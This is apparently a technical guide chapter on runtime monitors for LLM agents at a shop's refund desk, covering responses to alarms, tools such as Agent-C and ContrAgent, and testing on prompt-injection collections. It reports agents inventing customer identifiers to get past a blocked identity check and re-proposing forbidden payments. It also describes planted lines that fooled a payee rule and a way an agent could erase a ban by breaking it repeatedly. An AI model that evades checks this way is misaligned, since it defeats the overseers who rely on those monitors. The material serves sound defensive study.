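Some rules that cover several requests need more memory. To prevent customers from using one receipt for two refunds, a monitor has to record every receipt the desk has accepted. With 20 receipts, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sets of accepted receipts, but the monitor stores only the current set, which has at most 20 entries. This set keeps growing as the desk accepts more receipts, unless receipts expire.

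## Decide what happens when the monitor raises an alarm

The shop has to decide in advance how the desk responds to an alarm, because the monitor's verdict doesn't stop a payment by itself and a transfer can take less than a second. The table lists six responses, from mildest to most severe.

| Response | Example at the refund desk | When it is suitable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Record | Save the alarm for a weekly review | The action is easy to reverse, such as a duplicate note |
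| Warn the agent | Add "request A has no approval" to the paying agent's prompt | The action is reversible, or the alarm concerns a violation that may never happen, as with ProbGuard's probability threshold |
| Ask for a new action | Reject the payment and tell the agent to request a check first | The action is irreversible, but the agent has a permitted alternative |
| Block | Refuse a payment to an unknown account | The action is irreversible and no alternative is acceptable |
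| Hand over to a person | Hold the payment until an employee decides | The action is irreversible and the case is doubtful, as in objective 3 |
| Stop the run | End all work on the request | The agent keeps attempting forbidden payments, so its other actions are suspect too |

The desk must hold each action until the monitor returns a verdict, or asking for a new action, blocking and handing over won't work. Stopping the run is the most severe response but not always the safest, because it doesn't undo earlier actions and can leave work half finished, for example when the desk has sent a payment but not yet recorded it.

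Some actions are also harder to reverse than they look. An employee who deletes a false note from the case file does not undo the payment that another agent made because of it.

### What stopping a run can enforce

In 2000, Fred Schneider analysed what a monitor can enforce if all it can do is stop a run. His security automata read each action before it takes effect. The action goes ahead if the automaton has a transition for it from its current state; otherwise, the monitor stops the run. For objective 1, the automaton needs only the states *waiting* and *cleared*, with no transition for *pay* in *waiting*.

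Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, because it must stop the run at a particular event, and only safety properties guarantee that every violation has one. It can't enforce even some safety properties. If the shop promises a decision within 24 hours, the monitor can't keep that promise by stopping the agents, because time still passes. Stopping a request after 19 events does keep the desk within the limit in objective 2, but the customer never gets an answer.

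Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker later studied edit automata, which can also suppress actions and insert new ones. Suppose the shop requires a log entry after every payment:

G(pay → F log)

A monitor that can only stop the run cannot enforce this, because stopping between the payment and the log entry leaves the rule broken. An edit automaton can hold the payment back:

| Agent's proposed action | Actions that the monitor releases | Is the rule satisfied if the run ends here? |
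| --- | --- | --- |
| check | check | yes |
| pay | none | yes |
| log | pay, log | yes |

The monitor does not release the money unless the log entry appears. Ligatti and colleagues proved that edit automata can enforce many properties beyond safety, as long as a correct run keeps returning to points where all the actions so far satisfy the property. They also required the monitor to preserve the effect of runs that were already correct. Without this condition, a monitor that suppressed every action would count as enforcing most prohibitions.

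Holding an action back fails if the agent needs its result to continue. For example, the paying agent may need the bank's confirmation number to write the log entry, but the bank sends that number only after the payment. In that case the monitor should release the payment and insert the log entry itself.

Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, apply Schneider's approach to tool calls and find the same limit. If a rule requires a particular action next, their supervisor, ContrAgent, rejects every other action. If the rule requires the action only "eventually", ContrAgent never reaches a point where it can reject the others. It instead reminds the agent of the outstanding action at the end of the session and reports a violation if the agent still doesn't perform it.

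### Checking an action before it happens

Agent-C, which Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present, intervenes while the language model is writing a tool call. It works as follows:

1. The model generates the tool's name and then its arguments. Agent-C checks the type of each argument, for example that an amount is a number.
2. When the call is complete, Agent-C looks up any facts that the rules refer to, such as the original payment method for an order.
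3. It combines the rules, the trace so far and the proposed call into one logical formula. A solver, a program that determines whether a formula can be true, then checks whether any continuation of the run could still satisfy the rules.
4. If one could, the tool runs. Otherwise Agent-C discards the call, returns to the point before the tool's name, and has the model generate another.
5. After a fixed number of failed attempts, Agent-C records an error message, which the model can read at its next step.

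Returning to an earlier point in the text requires access to the model's token probabilities, so for commercial models such as GPT-5, Agent-C resends the whole prompt instead. In a test with the small model Qwen3-8B on retail tasks, resending the prompt lowered the share of completed tasks from 42.1% to 36.5% and raised the average output from 359 to 600 tokens.

AgentSpec uses simpler rules with three parts: an event that triggers the rule, conditions to check, and a response such as blocking, logging or redirecting the action. At the refund desk, *pay* could trigger a rule that blocks the payment if approval is missing. According to Dantas and colleagues, AgentSpec prevented more than 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents and all hazardous actions by household agents, and it achieved full compliance in driving tests. Each rule took milliseconds to check.

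Those figures don't show whether the agents still finished their work, but Kamath and colleagues measured this in tests that included AgentSpec. They used τ-bench, a set of 115 retail and 50 airline tasks that simulate customer service, with a language model playing the customer. In the table, "conformance" is the share of tasks in which the agent followed the written policy, and "success" is the share in which it also completed the task.

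| Model and monitor | Retail conformance | Retail success | Airline conformance | Airline success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B, none | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, none | 93.0% | 76.5% | 70.0% | 42.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 43.5% |
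| GPT-5, none | 91.9% | 71.0% | 71.3% | 38.0% |
| GPT-5, Agent-C | 100% | 73.6% | 100% | 42.8% |

Some of the gain in success follows from the definition, which counts a task as a success only if the model followed the policy. Without a monitor, Qwen3-32B followed the policy in 37.7% of retail tasks, so it could not have succeeded in more than that. Kamath and colleagues wrote the AgentSpec rules themselves, so the comparison between the two monitors also depends on how well they translated the policies into AgentSpec's language. On the airline tasks, AgentSpec had slightly more successes than Agent-C, although it let through more violations.

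Tasks with Qwen3-32B took an average of 333 seconds without a monitor, 409 with AgentSpec and 480 with Agent-C. These times cover the whole conversation, including any extra steps the agent took after a rejection.

The tests also included 17 retail tasks in which the simulated customer pursued a forbidden goal. In one, the customer demanded a refund to a PayPal account for a credit card purchase. Without a monitor, Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the refund even though its instructions prohibited it. With Agent-C, it refused and passed the case to a person. Across all 17 tasks, Claude achieved the harmful goal in 29.4% of runs without a monitor and in none with Agent-C.

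### Telling the agent why

A rejected agent does better if it learns what was wrong. In Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo (2025), in *LogicGuard*, a program checks each proposed action against rules in temporal logic and, if the action breaks one, names the rule and has the acting model choose again. A second language model, the critic, reads the records of completed runs and writes new rules of the form

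G(s → X a)

where *s* describes a situation and *a* allows or forbids an action in the next step. For the refund desk, the critic might write "if the case file already contains the receipt, do not ask for it again".

The number of simulated household tasks completed rose from 47 to 72 out of 100. But Gokhale and colleagues ran the critic for up to two rounds on the tasks that had failed, so they tested the new rules on the same tasks that the rules came from. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the extra attempts. When the agent had to mine a diamond in Minecraft, successes rose from four of five runs to all five, the average number of actions fell from 45.5 to 35.8, and the share of failed actions fell from 23% to 4.5%. Gokhale and colleagues give LogicGuard's delay in actions rather than seconds, and every rejection adds another call to the acting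 model.

Most of these rules prevent wasted effort, not harm. LogicGuard deletes a rule once the agent has tried to break it a certain number of times, which is a reasonable way to remove a bad efficiency rule. But if this method were applied to objective 1, an agent could remove the ban on unapproved payments by attempting such payments enough times.

ContrAgent keeps its rules fixed. Each rule is a contract with an assumption and a guarantee, as in assume-guarantee reasoning, but ContrAgent checks the contract while the agent runs. At the refund desk, a contract could assume that the approval service supplies valid data and guarantee that the paying agent pays only approved amounts. If the data is invalid, ContrAgent reports a failed assumption, so the engineers know not to look for the fault in the paying agent.

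Before a tool runs, ContrAgent tests the proposed call against every contract. If the call would permanently violate a contract, ContrAgent removes the proposal from the trace and, depending on the contract, blocks the call, redirects it to a safe alternative or passes it to a person. The agent receives a message with the reason and, where possible, the required next step, such as "call check_policy first".

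Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, which has tasks from seven areas of customer service. The written procedure permits some tasks and forbids others. They ran 40 tasks per area with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which took a median of 1.96 seconds per task without a safeguard.

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked | Median extra time per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
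| None | 91% | 32% | – |
| Procedure in the agent's prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.91 s |
| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.14 s |

With a weaker Gemini model, ContrAgent still blocked 98% of forbidden tasks, but completion of permitted tasks fell to 68%. Feedback helps only if the agent uses it. In the healthcare tasks, completion fell from 90% to 83% because Gemini 2.5 Flash didn't try again after receiving the message, although it could have.

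The contracts did worse in a separate test on 5,435 recorded unsafe runs from 23 models. They missed about 25% of the runs, mainly because no contract covered the violation. For Gemini 2.5 Flash they missed 45% of 95 unsafe runs, which is hard to reconcile with the 98% in the live test. Two of the three authors also work at Sponsio Labs, whose software was the starting point for ContrAgent, so an independent test would be valuable.

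### What 100% conformance covers

A result of 100% conformance covers only the written properties on the tested tasks. Agent-C's proof shows that it rejects calls that break the formulas, but doesn't establish that the formulas express everything the shop wants. If the only rule is that a refund must go to the original card, Agent-C will permit a refund for an item the customer never returned.

The desk can also conform to the policy without being useful. Qwen3-32B with Agent-C followed the policy in every retail run but did not complete 46.7% of the tasks correctly.

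Blocking can even prevent agents from getting much useful work done. Dantas and colleagues describe a τ-bench study in which the safeguard intercepted up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. After a block, the agents looked for other unsafe routes, such as inventing customer identifiers to get past an identity check. Agent-C's identity rule closes that route by requiring the identified customer to own the order. The 5% figure comes from a single study and may not hold for other agents, but it is a good reason for the shop to measure completed refunds as well as blocked payments.

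### Two payments cleared against the same old state

A permission that was correct when the monitor gave it can be wrong by the time the agent uses it. Kamath and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that no other process changes the data the tools use. That assumption does not hold at a desk where two agents make payments.

Suppose both agents take up request A, which is approved for 40 euros. A rule allows a payment only if the request is approved and unpaid.

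| Step | First paying agent | Second paying agent | Case file | Total paid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Proposes a payment; check finds "approved, unpaid" and permits it | – | unpaid | 0 euros |
| 2 | – | Proposes a payment; check finds "approved, unpaid" and permits it | unpaid | 0 euros |
| 3 | Pays 40 euros | – | paid | 40 euros |
| 4 | – | Pays 40 euros | paid | 80 euros |

Both checks applied the rule correctly to the state they found. Objective 1 also holds, because the approval came before both payments. A central monitor makes the same mistake if it updates its state only when it receives the record of a payment.

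The remedy is for the monitor to check the request's state and reserve the request in one indivisible step. The request moves from *unpaid* to *reserved* when the monitor permits the first payment, and to *paid* when the bank confirms it. When the second agent tries to pay, the monitor finds the request already *reserved* and rejects the payment.

If the first agent crashes after reserving a request, the request stays in *reserved*, and the monitor's state doesn't show whether the refund was paid. Releasing the reservation after a time limit could bring back the double payment. The desk should first ask the bank whether it has paid, or give each refund a unique number that the bank accepts only once, so that the desk can safely send the payment again.

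When a case goes to a person, much more time passes between the check and the action, so the customer has more time to change the request after the employee approves it. The monitor should therefore tie each permission to a specific request, amount and account, and check all three again immediately before the payment.

### Deadlock and endless retries

In a deadlock, no permitted action can move the work forward. Suppose one rule forbids payment until the case file contains the bank's confirmation number, and another forbids entering that number before the payment:

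¬pay W number

¬number W pay

The desk can never pay. ContrAgent looks for conflicting contracts before the system runs by testing whether some trace satisfies all of them together. These two rules would pass that test, because a trace with neither a payment nor a confirmation number satisfies both. To find the deadlock, the engineers have to add the desired outcome, F pay, to the test, which then fails because no trace satisfies all three formulas.

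Agents can also block one another through reservations. One paying agent may reserve request A and wait for the daily budget while the other has reserved the budget and is waiting for request A. This circular wait cannot occur if every agent has to reserve the budget before any request.

In a system that asks the model for a new action after a rejection, retries cause trouble more often than deadlocks, because the model may propose the same forbidden payment again in different words. Agent-C limits the attempts at a single call, but the model can start another series of attempts after the error message. The shop therefore also needs a limit for the whole request, such as handing it to a person after three rejections. The repetition alarm from a learned state machine could trigger the same handover.

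The 20-event limit in objective 2 may not stop an agent that makes only forbidden proposals. ContrAgent removes rejected proposals from its trace, so they would never count toward the limit. The monitor should count rejections separately.

When LogicGuard's rules leave no action available, it falls back to a minimal set of rules written by people, and the critic later relaxes the rules that caused the problem. The refund desk could do the same with rules about efficiency. For its three objectives, handing the request to a person is safer than suspending a rule.

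### When the monitor itself fails

A monitor can crash, respond too late or lose its connection to the payment tool. The shop then has to choose between halting, which delays honest customers, and continuing without the monitor's protection.

Whether to halt or continue during a monitor outage can depend on the action. The desk can keep reading letters and drafting replies if it keeps a record for later checking, but it should usually halt payments. With the 2.2% risk of a violation calculated earlier and a refund of 40 euros, each unmonitored payment has an expected loss of up to 0.88 euros. If an hour's delay costs the shop 0.50 euros per customer, halting costs less than this maximum loss in a one-hour outage but more in a two-hour outage.

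This calculation assumes that the outage is an accident. If customers learn that payments continue without checks during an outage, someone may overload the monitor deliberately, and the 2.2% no longer applies. If the system halts payments instead, the same person could stop all refunds. An employee who can release urgent payments by hand limits the damage.

Agent-C halts individual actions in this way. It discards a call unless its solver confirms within two minutes that the rules can still be satisfied, so a timeout has the same effect as a violation. The shop needs an equally clear rule for verdicts such as "unknown", which a central monitor reports when records are missing.

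Halting also has to work when the monitor fails and nobody notices. For every transfer, the payment tool could require a single-use permission from the monitor that expires after a few seconds. If the monitor crashes, no permissions arrive and payments stop.

After a restart, the monitor should recover its state by replaying the stored events of each open request, including reservations, and querying the bank about any payment whose outcome is missing from the record. Putting every open request in *waiting* would block payments that already have an approval, while putting them all in *cleared* would permit payments that have none.

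## Test whether the monitor works

A monitor can go wrong at several points. Its transitions may not match the formula, the labeller may misread messages, the rule may leave out something the shop cares about, and the agents may behave differently once the monitor starts to block them. No single test can detect all of these faults. The engineers should therefore run five, starting with those that can't affect customers:

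1. Check the monitor against its formula on short artificial traces.
2. Replay recorded traces in which people have marked the violations.
3. Inject faults into a test copy of the desk.
4. Run the monitor silently beside the live desk, so that it records alarms but blocks nothing.
5. Let it intervene, at first on only some of the requests.

### What to measure

| Measure | Definition | Example at the refund desk |
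| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed violations | Share of runs with a violation in which the monitor raises no alarm | An unapproved payment gets the verdict "holds" |
| False alarms | Share of runs without a violation in which it raises an alarm | The labeller overlooks "Fine by me", and the monitor flags an approved payment |
| Warning time | Time or number of events between the alarm and the violation | The alarm comes at the second retry, three events before the payment |
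| Delay | Time that the monitor adds to each event | The transfer waits 5 milliseconds for a verdict |
| Effect on task completion | Change in the share of requests that the desk completes correctly and without a violation | Fewer customers receive a refund they are owed |

Dantas and colleagues call the share in the last row the safe success rate. The engineers also have to state whether they count events or runs, because small error rates per event add up over a run. The figures below count runs.

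### Why most alarms may be false

Suppose 1 request in 200 contains a violation. The monitor catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the others. For 10,000 requests, the expected numbers are:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Violation | 47.5 | 2.5 | 50 |
| No violation | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 |
| Total | 246.5 | 9,753.5 | 10,000 |

Only 47.5 of the 246.5 alarms, or about 19%, are correct. Catching every violation would raise that share to just 20%, whereas cutting the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% would raise it to 70%. If a review costs 12 euros and each violation costs the shop 40 euros, reviewing all the alarms costs 2,958 euros and saves 1,900. To save money overall, the shop would need fewer false alarms or a cheaper response to each alarm.

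Test collections can hide this problem because failures are common in them. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) reports at least one failure in 75.3% of the 1,642 traces in MAST-Data, a public collection of multi-agent runs. At that violation rate, 99% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct. Engineers can take the rates of missed violations and false alarms from a test collection, but they have to recalculate the share of correct alarms for their own desk.

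### Check the monitor against its formula

One way to test a monitor is to compare it with a separately written program on all short traces, as Ferrando does. Another is to change a trace in a way that has a predictable effect on the verdict. For objective 1, swapping *approve* and *pay* must change the verdict, as must giving the approval another request's number, but adding a *log* event must not. For objective 2, adding a *log* event just before the deadline should change the verdict, because it uses up one of the 20 events.

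*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* reports 780 tests of this type, and MonPoly gave the expected verdict in all of them. It was also right on all 1,400 artificial traces, including cases just inside and just outside a time limit. These results show that the logic's operators work as specified, but they are no evidence that the rules catch real attacks, because the researchers wrote the traces to fit the rules.

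### Replay recorded attacks

The main part of the same October 2026 study replays traces from three existing collections through MonPoly, without running any agent:

- AgentDojo contains runs in which an attacker plants instructions in data that the agent reads, such as an email. The study concentrates on GPT-4o, with 6,680 attacked runs and 123 harmless ones. The attack succeeded in 1,931 runs.
- STAC contains 483 attacks built from chains of tool calls. Each call looks harmless on its own, and the harm comes at the last step.
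- R-Judge contains 301 unsafe and 270 safe records of agents at work.

The study uses five properties, each requiring approval before one type of action: deleting or cancelling something, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out, and changing settings or operating devices. A program assigns each tool call to a type by searching the tool's name for words such as "delete" or "transfer".

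| Collection | Unsafe runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AgentDojo (successful attacks) | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| STAC | 347 of 483 (71.8%) | No harmless runs in the collection |
| R-Judge | 71 of 301 (23.6%) | 44 of 270 (16.3%) |

At the AgentDojo rates, if one run in 200 contained a violation, only about 1.2% of alarms would be correct. The study therefore recommends using these general rules to choose runs for human review, not for blocking.

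The rules do badly mainly because the traces contain almost no approvals. Each AgentDojo run has a single message from the user, who gets no chance to approve anything later. The rule "no transfer without an approval" therefore forbids every transfer, and a list of suspicious words would have flagged the same runs. In STAC, only three of the 483 chains contain an approval before the harmful step. This shortage is specific to attack collections. In τ-bench, where simulated customers answer the agent, the customer gives permission before the agent changes any data in 52.5% of 1,980 runs. But τ-bench doesn't label attacks, so the study could not measure detection there.

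More specific rules did better. One flags a transfer only if the payee has never appeared in the account's records, and another flags an email only if the address has never appeared in the user's directory or calendar.

| AgentDojo tasks | Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Banking | Any financial action | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Banking | Transfer to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% |
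| Office work | Any sending of data | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Office work | Email to an unknown address | 39.2% | 10.9% |

The banking rule lost about an eighth of the detections and removed almost half of the false alarms. The test had only 25 harmless banking runs and 46 harmless office runs, but the reduction also appeared when the researchers combined runs from many models. The extremely small p-values they report for it add little, because a narrower rule can only remove alarms, so chance could not have produced an increase.

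The general rules raised an alarm before the final harmful call in 52.4% of successful AgentDojo attacks, at that call in 17.7%, and never in 29.9%. The median early alarm came one tool call before that final call. The user's legitimate task, rather than the attack, may have triggered some of these alarms, since the rules also raise alarms on many harmless runs.

The study doesn't compare the monitor with a language model judge or any other live defence. It checks the STAC result with DejaVu and with VeriMon, a version of MonPoly whose algorithm has a machine-checked proof of correctness. Both flagged the same 347 chains, which makes a programming error in the monitor unlikely. But all the monitors received the same labels, so their agreement doesn't show that the labels were right.

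An early version of the labels was wrong. The program searched for "ack", short for "acknowledge", as a sign of approval. It found those letters in "invite_user_to_slack" and so counted 595 ordinary calls in the Slack messaging tasks as approvals. Each one suppressed every later alarm in its run. Correcting the mistake raised detection in those tasks from 40.3% to 63.9%. Before replaying its own traces, the shop should have a person label a sample of events and compare those labels with the labeller's.

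### What replay cannot show

Because a recorded agent can't respond to an alarm, replay can't show whether a blocked agent would give up, find a permitted route or try another forbidden one, as agents did in the τ-bench study of blocked actions described by Dantas and colleagues. It also can't show how many harmless tasks would fail because of false alarms, since an agent might recover by asking the user.

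Rules with time limits need timestamps, which all three collections lack. The researchers tested such rules only on logs they had written themselves. They recommend that future collections record 12 fields for each event, including the time, the acting agent, the source of the data, any approval number, and the state before and after. The refund desk can record all 12, so its own past requests would be a better test than any of the three collections.

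### Which failures can a monitor detect?

A monitor that checks the order of events is unlikely to catch every failure. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes 14 types of failure. In the October 2025 version, 44.2% of the failures it counted come from the system's design, 32.3% from misalignment between agents, and 23.5% from faulty checking of the result. The table sorts the 14 types by what a monitor at the refund desk would need to detect them, rather than by where they arise, as the paper does.

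| What detection needs | Types of failure | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Order of events, and which agent performed them | Disobeying the role, repeating steps, restarting the conversation, not recognising when to stop, stopping too early, missing or incomplete verification | The desk pays before anyone has checked the receipt |
| Judgement of content | Disobeying the task, losing the conversation history, not asking for clarification, drifting off the task, ignoring another agent's input, acting against one's own reasoning | The checking agent approves a refund after the return period has ended |
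| Evidence that may be missing from the record | Withholding information, incorrect verification | A forged receipt passes the check |

The boundaries depend on what the desk records. *Maat* (2026) proposes fixed checks for several of these failures. For example, a program can catch some withheld information by rejecting handovers with an empty required field, which requires no judgement of content. It can also find ignored input by comparing names and numbers before and after a handover. The paper describes this as conceptual coverage, not a solution.

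Some failures also lie outside the 14 types. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) finds such failures when agents work for different people and keep private information. The taxonomy also omits errors in the timing of shared memory. The 600 runs in which Khan found no stale generation came from MAST-Data, which Cemri and colleagues labelled for task-level failures.

Labels are uncertain when identifying a failure takes judgement. A language model assigned most of the labels in the dataset behind *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*. *Aegis* (2025) gives the model's agreement with people as κ = 0.77, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In *MASIF* (2026), two people reviewed 45 traces that a language model had already searched for failures. They found 21 more, of which both reviewers found only five. A missed-violation rate based on such labels may therefore be too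 low.

### Language model judges and graph-based detectors

The two main alternatives to a state monitor are a language model that judges the run and a detector that looks for unusual patterns in a graph of the agents' interactions. None of the following comparisons includes all three.

*NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) compared a monitor with a GPT-4o judge on the same 200 cases. The monitor applies fixed rules and a learned risk score to an agent's planned tool calls. It isn't a full state machine, but it has the same strengths and weaknesses as one that relies on structured events. Both were scored on F1, which combines the share of unsafe cases caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and has a maximum of 1. The judge scored 0.956 and took about 1,200 milliseconds, while the monitor scored 0.881 and took 0.2 milliseconds.

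The choice of rules can matter more than the type of detector. On R-Judge, NEXUS scored 0.861, while the five general properties in the AgentDojo study scored 0.34. Both monitors use fixed rules, but NEXUS also checks each call's arguments for things like passwords and suspicious addresses.

Judges did much worse in *MAADBench* (2026), which tests detectors of abnormal multi-agent runs. Variants of the Gemma model reached an AUROC of about 0.57 to 0.63, not far above chance. Detectors that cost much less to run reached about 0.79 to 0.80. The Gemma models had to answer with a single "yes" or "no", so the result may not apply to stronger judges that can reason first. In *MAESTRO* (2026), several judges given the same answers and the same definitions of failure sometimes named different causes.

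Graph-based detectors have mixed results too. In *CatchBench* (2026), a general-purpose graph detector scored below random guessing. *CatchBench* also adapted other graph methods to its data, and it warns that a weak score for an adapted version doesn't count against the original tool. Some systems combine graphs with language model judges. *SentinelAgent* (2025), for example, builds a graph of the interactions and then has a language model judge it.

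For the refund desk, a state monitor is the better choice for the three objectives because it is fast and gives repeatable verdicts. A judge could examine the content of selected cases, such as large refunds. An anomaly detector may help find problems that nobody has written a rule for, but people have to review its alarms.

### Inject faults and attacks

Violations are rare in normal operation, so the engineers have to create some to test the monitor. *Aegis* shows that this can work on a large scale. It inserts the 14 types of failure into runs from six multi-agent frameworks, and its dataset contains 9,533 labelled runs. Experts classified a sample without seeing the labels, and their classifications agreed with the inserted failures at κ = 0.81.

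At the refund desk, the engineers should include faults in the record as well as in the agents' behaviour:

| Injected fault | Correct result |
| --- | --- |
| Delete the record of an approval | "Unknown" if a gap in the event numbers reveals the loss, and never "holds" |
| Delete the record of a payment | A comparison with the bank's records reveals the payment |
| Claim in a customer's letter that a colleague has approved the refund | The request stays in *waiting*, and the desk blocks the payment |
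| Give an approval for request A the number of request B | The desk blocks the payment on B |
| Split one large refund into ten small ones, each with an approval | The monitor for objective 1 reports "holds", so the shop needs another rule |

The letter tests provenance, meaning where information came from. The monitor in the AgentDojo study got this wrong. Its rule about unknown payees trusted any payee in a line that looked like an account record. When the researchers planted one such line in the text the agent read, the monitor accepted the attacker's account in 94% of the 403 attacked banking runs it had previously flagged. The same trick defeated the rule about email addresses in 99% of 203 runs.

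The fix was to trust a payee only if it appeared in the result of a lookup the agent had actually made. With this change, none of the planted lines succeeded, and the numbers of attacks detected and harmless runs flagged stayed the same. The two versions gave identical results on runs without planted lines, so ordinary replay would not have revealed the weakness. The stricter version still fails if an attacker can forge the lookup or control the tool that answers it.

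The refund desk could likewise accept an approval only if it came from the approval tool in reply to the checking agent's call about that request. Digital signatures would make stored events harder to forge or alter. Neither measure helps if a customer tricks the checking agent into issuing a genuine approval.

Provenance also doesn't help when the harm consists entirely of permitted steps. AgentHarm pairs harmful tasks with harmless versions that often use the same tools. NEXUS scored an F1 of 0.591 there, the same as its rules scored alone. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless tasks, flagging every task would score 0.667. To separate such cases, a monitor needs information about the request's purpose or a rule about the combined result, such as a limit on refunds per customer.

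### Run it silently, then let it intervene

Running the monitor silently gives the first realistic false-alarm rate, because real customers write letters that no test designer thought of. Employees review every alarm, and the engineers measure the delay under normal load. If there is one violation in every 200 requests, the desk needs to process about 2,000 requests to encounter ten violations.

Silent operation is much less useful for counting missed violations. In the earlier example, only 2.5 of the 9,753.5 requests without an alarm contain a violation, so a random sample of 500 of these requests has about a 12% chance of including any. For objective 1, it is better to compare all payments with the bank's records and the approval tool's own log. The engineers have to rely mainly on injected faults for violations that need judgement.

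Once the monitor can block payments, the shop should turn blocking on for a random set of requests and compare them with the rest, where the monitor only raises alarms. If every false alarm ended in a lost refund, a 2% false-alarm rate would lower the completion rate by about two percentage points. An 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 88% at the 5% significance level requires about 3,800 requests in each group. If the monitor raises an alarm in the group without blocking, people should review the payment so that the shop doesn't knowingly let violations through.

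### When to test again

Switching to a new model can make an unchanged monitor much less effective. Zhang (2026), in *Why Formal Monitors Fail*, derived eight rules from attacks on GPT-4o mini and then ran the same monitor with eight models. It caught 69% of attacks on GPT-4o mini, 54% on GPT-4.1, 25% on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is a small study by one researcher, and its rules describe particular sequences of tool calls. A rule such as objective 1 should depend less on the model because it forbids the payment whatever steps lead to it, but the labeller may still fail if the new model words its approvals differently.

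The tests to repeat depend on the change:

| Change | Tests to repeat |
| --- | --- |
| An agent's model or prompt | Fault injection and silent operation, then replay of newly recorded traces |
| The labeller's model or prompt | Replay of traces with known labels, then silent operation |
| A new or renamed tool | Labelling of its events, fault injection and silent operation |
| A rule | All five |

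Replaying the old traces is not enough after an agent changes, because they record the old agent's behaviour and an unchanged monitor will give the same verdicts as before. If the supplier can update a model without notice, the shop should request a fixed version or send a small set of test requests through a copy of the desk every day. Until the new tests are complete, the shop can keep the old model in service or have a person confirm each payment.
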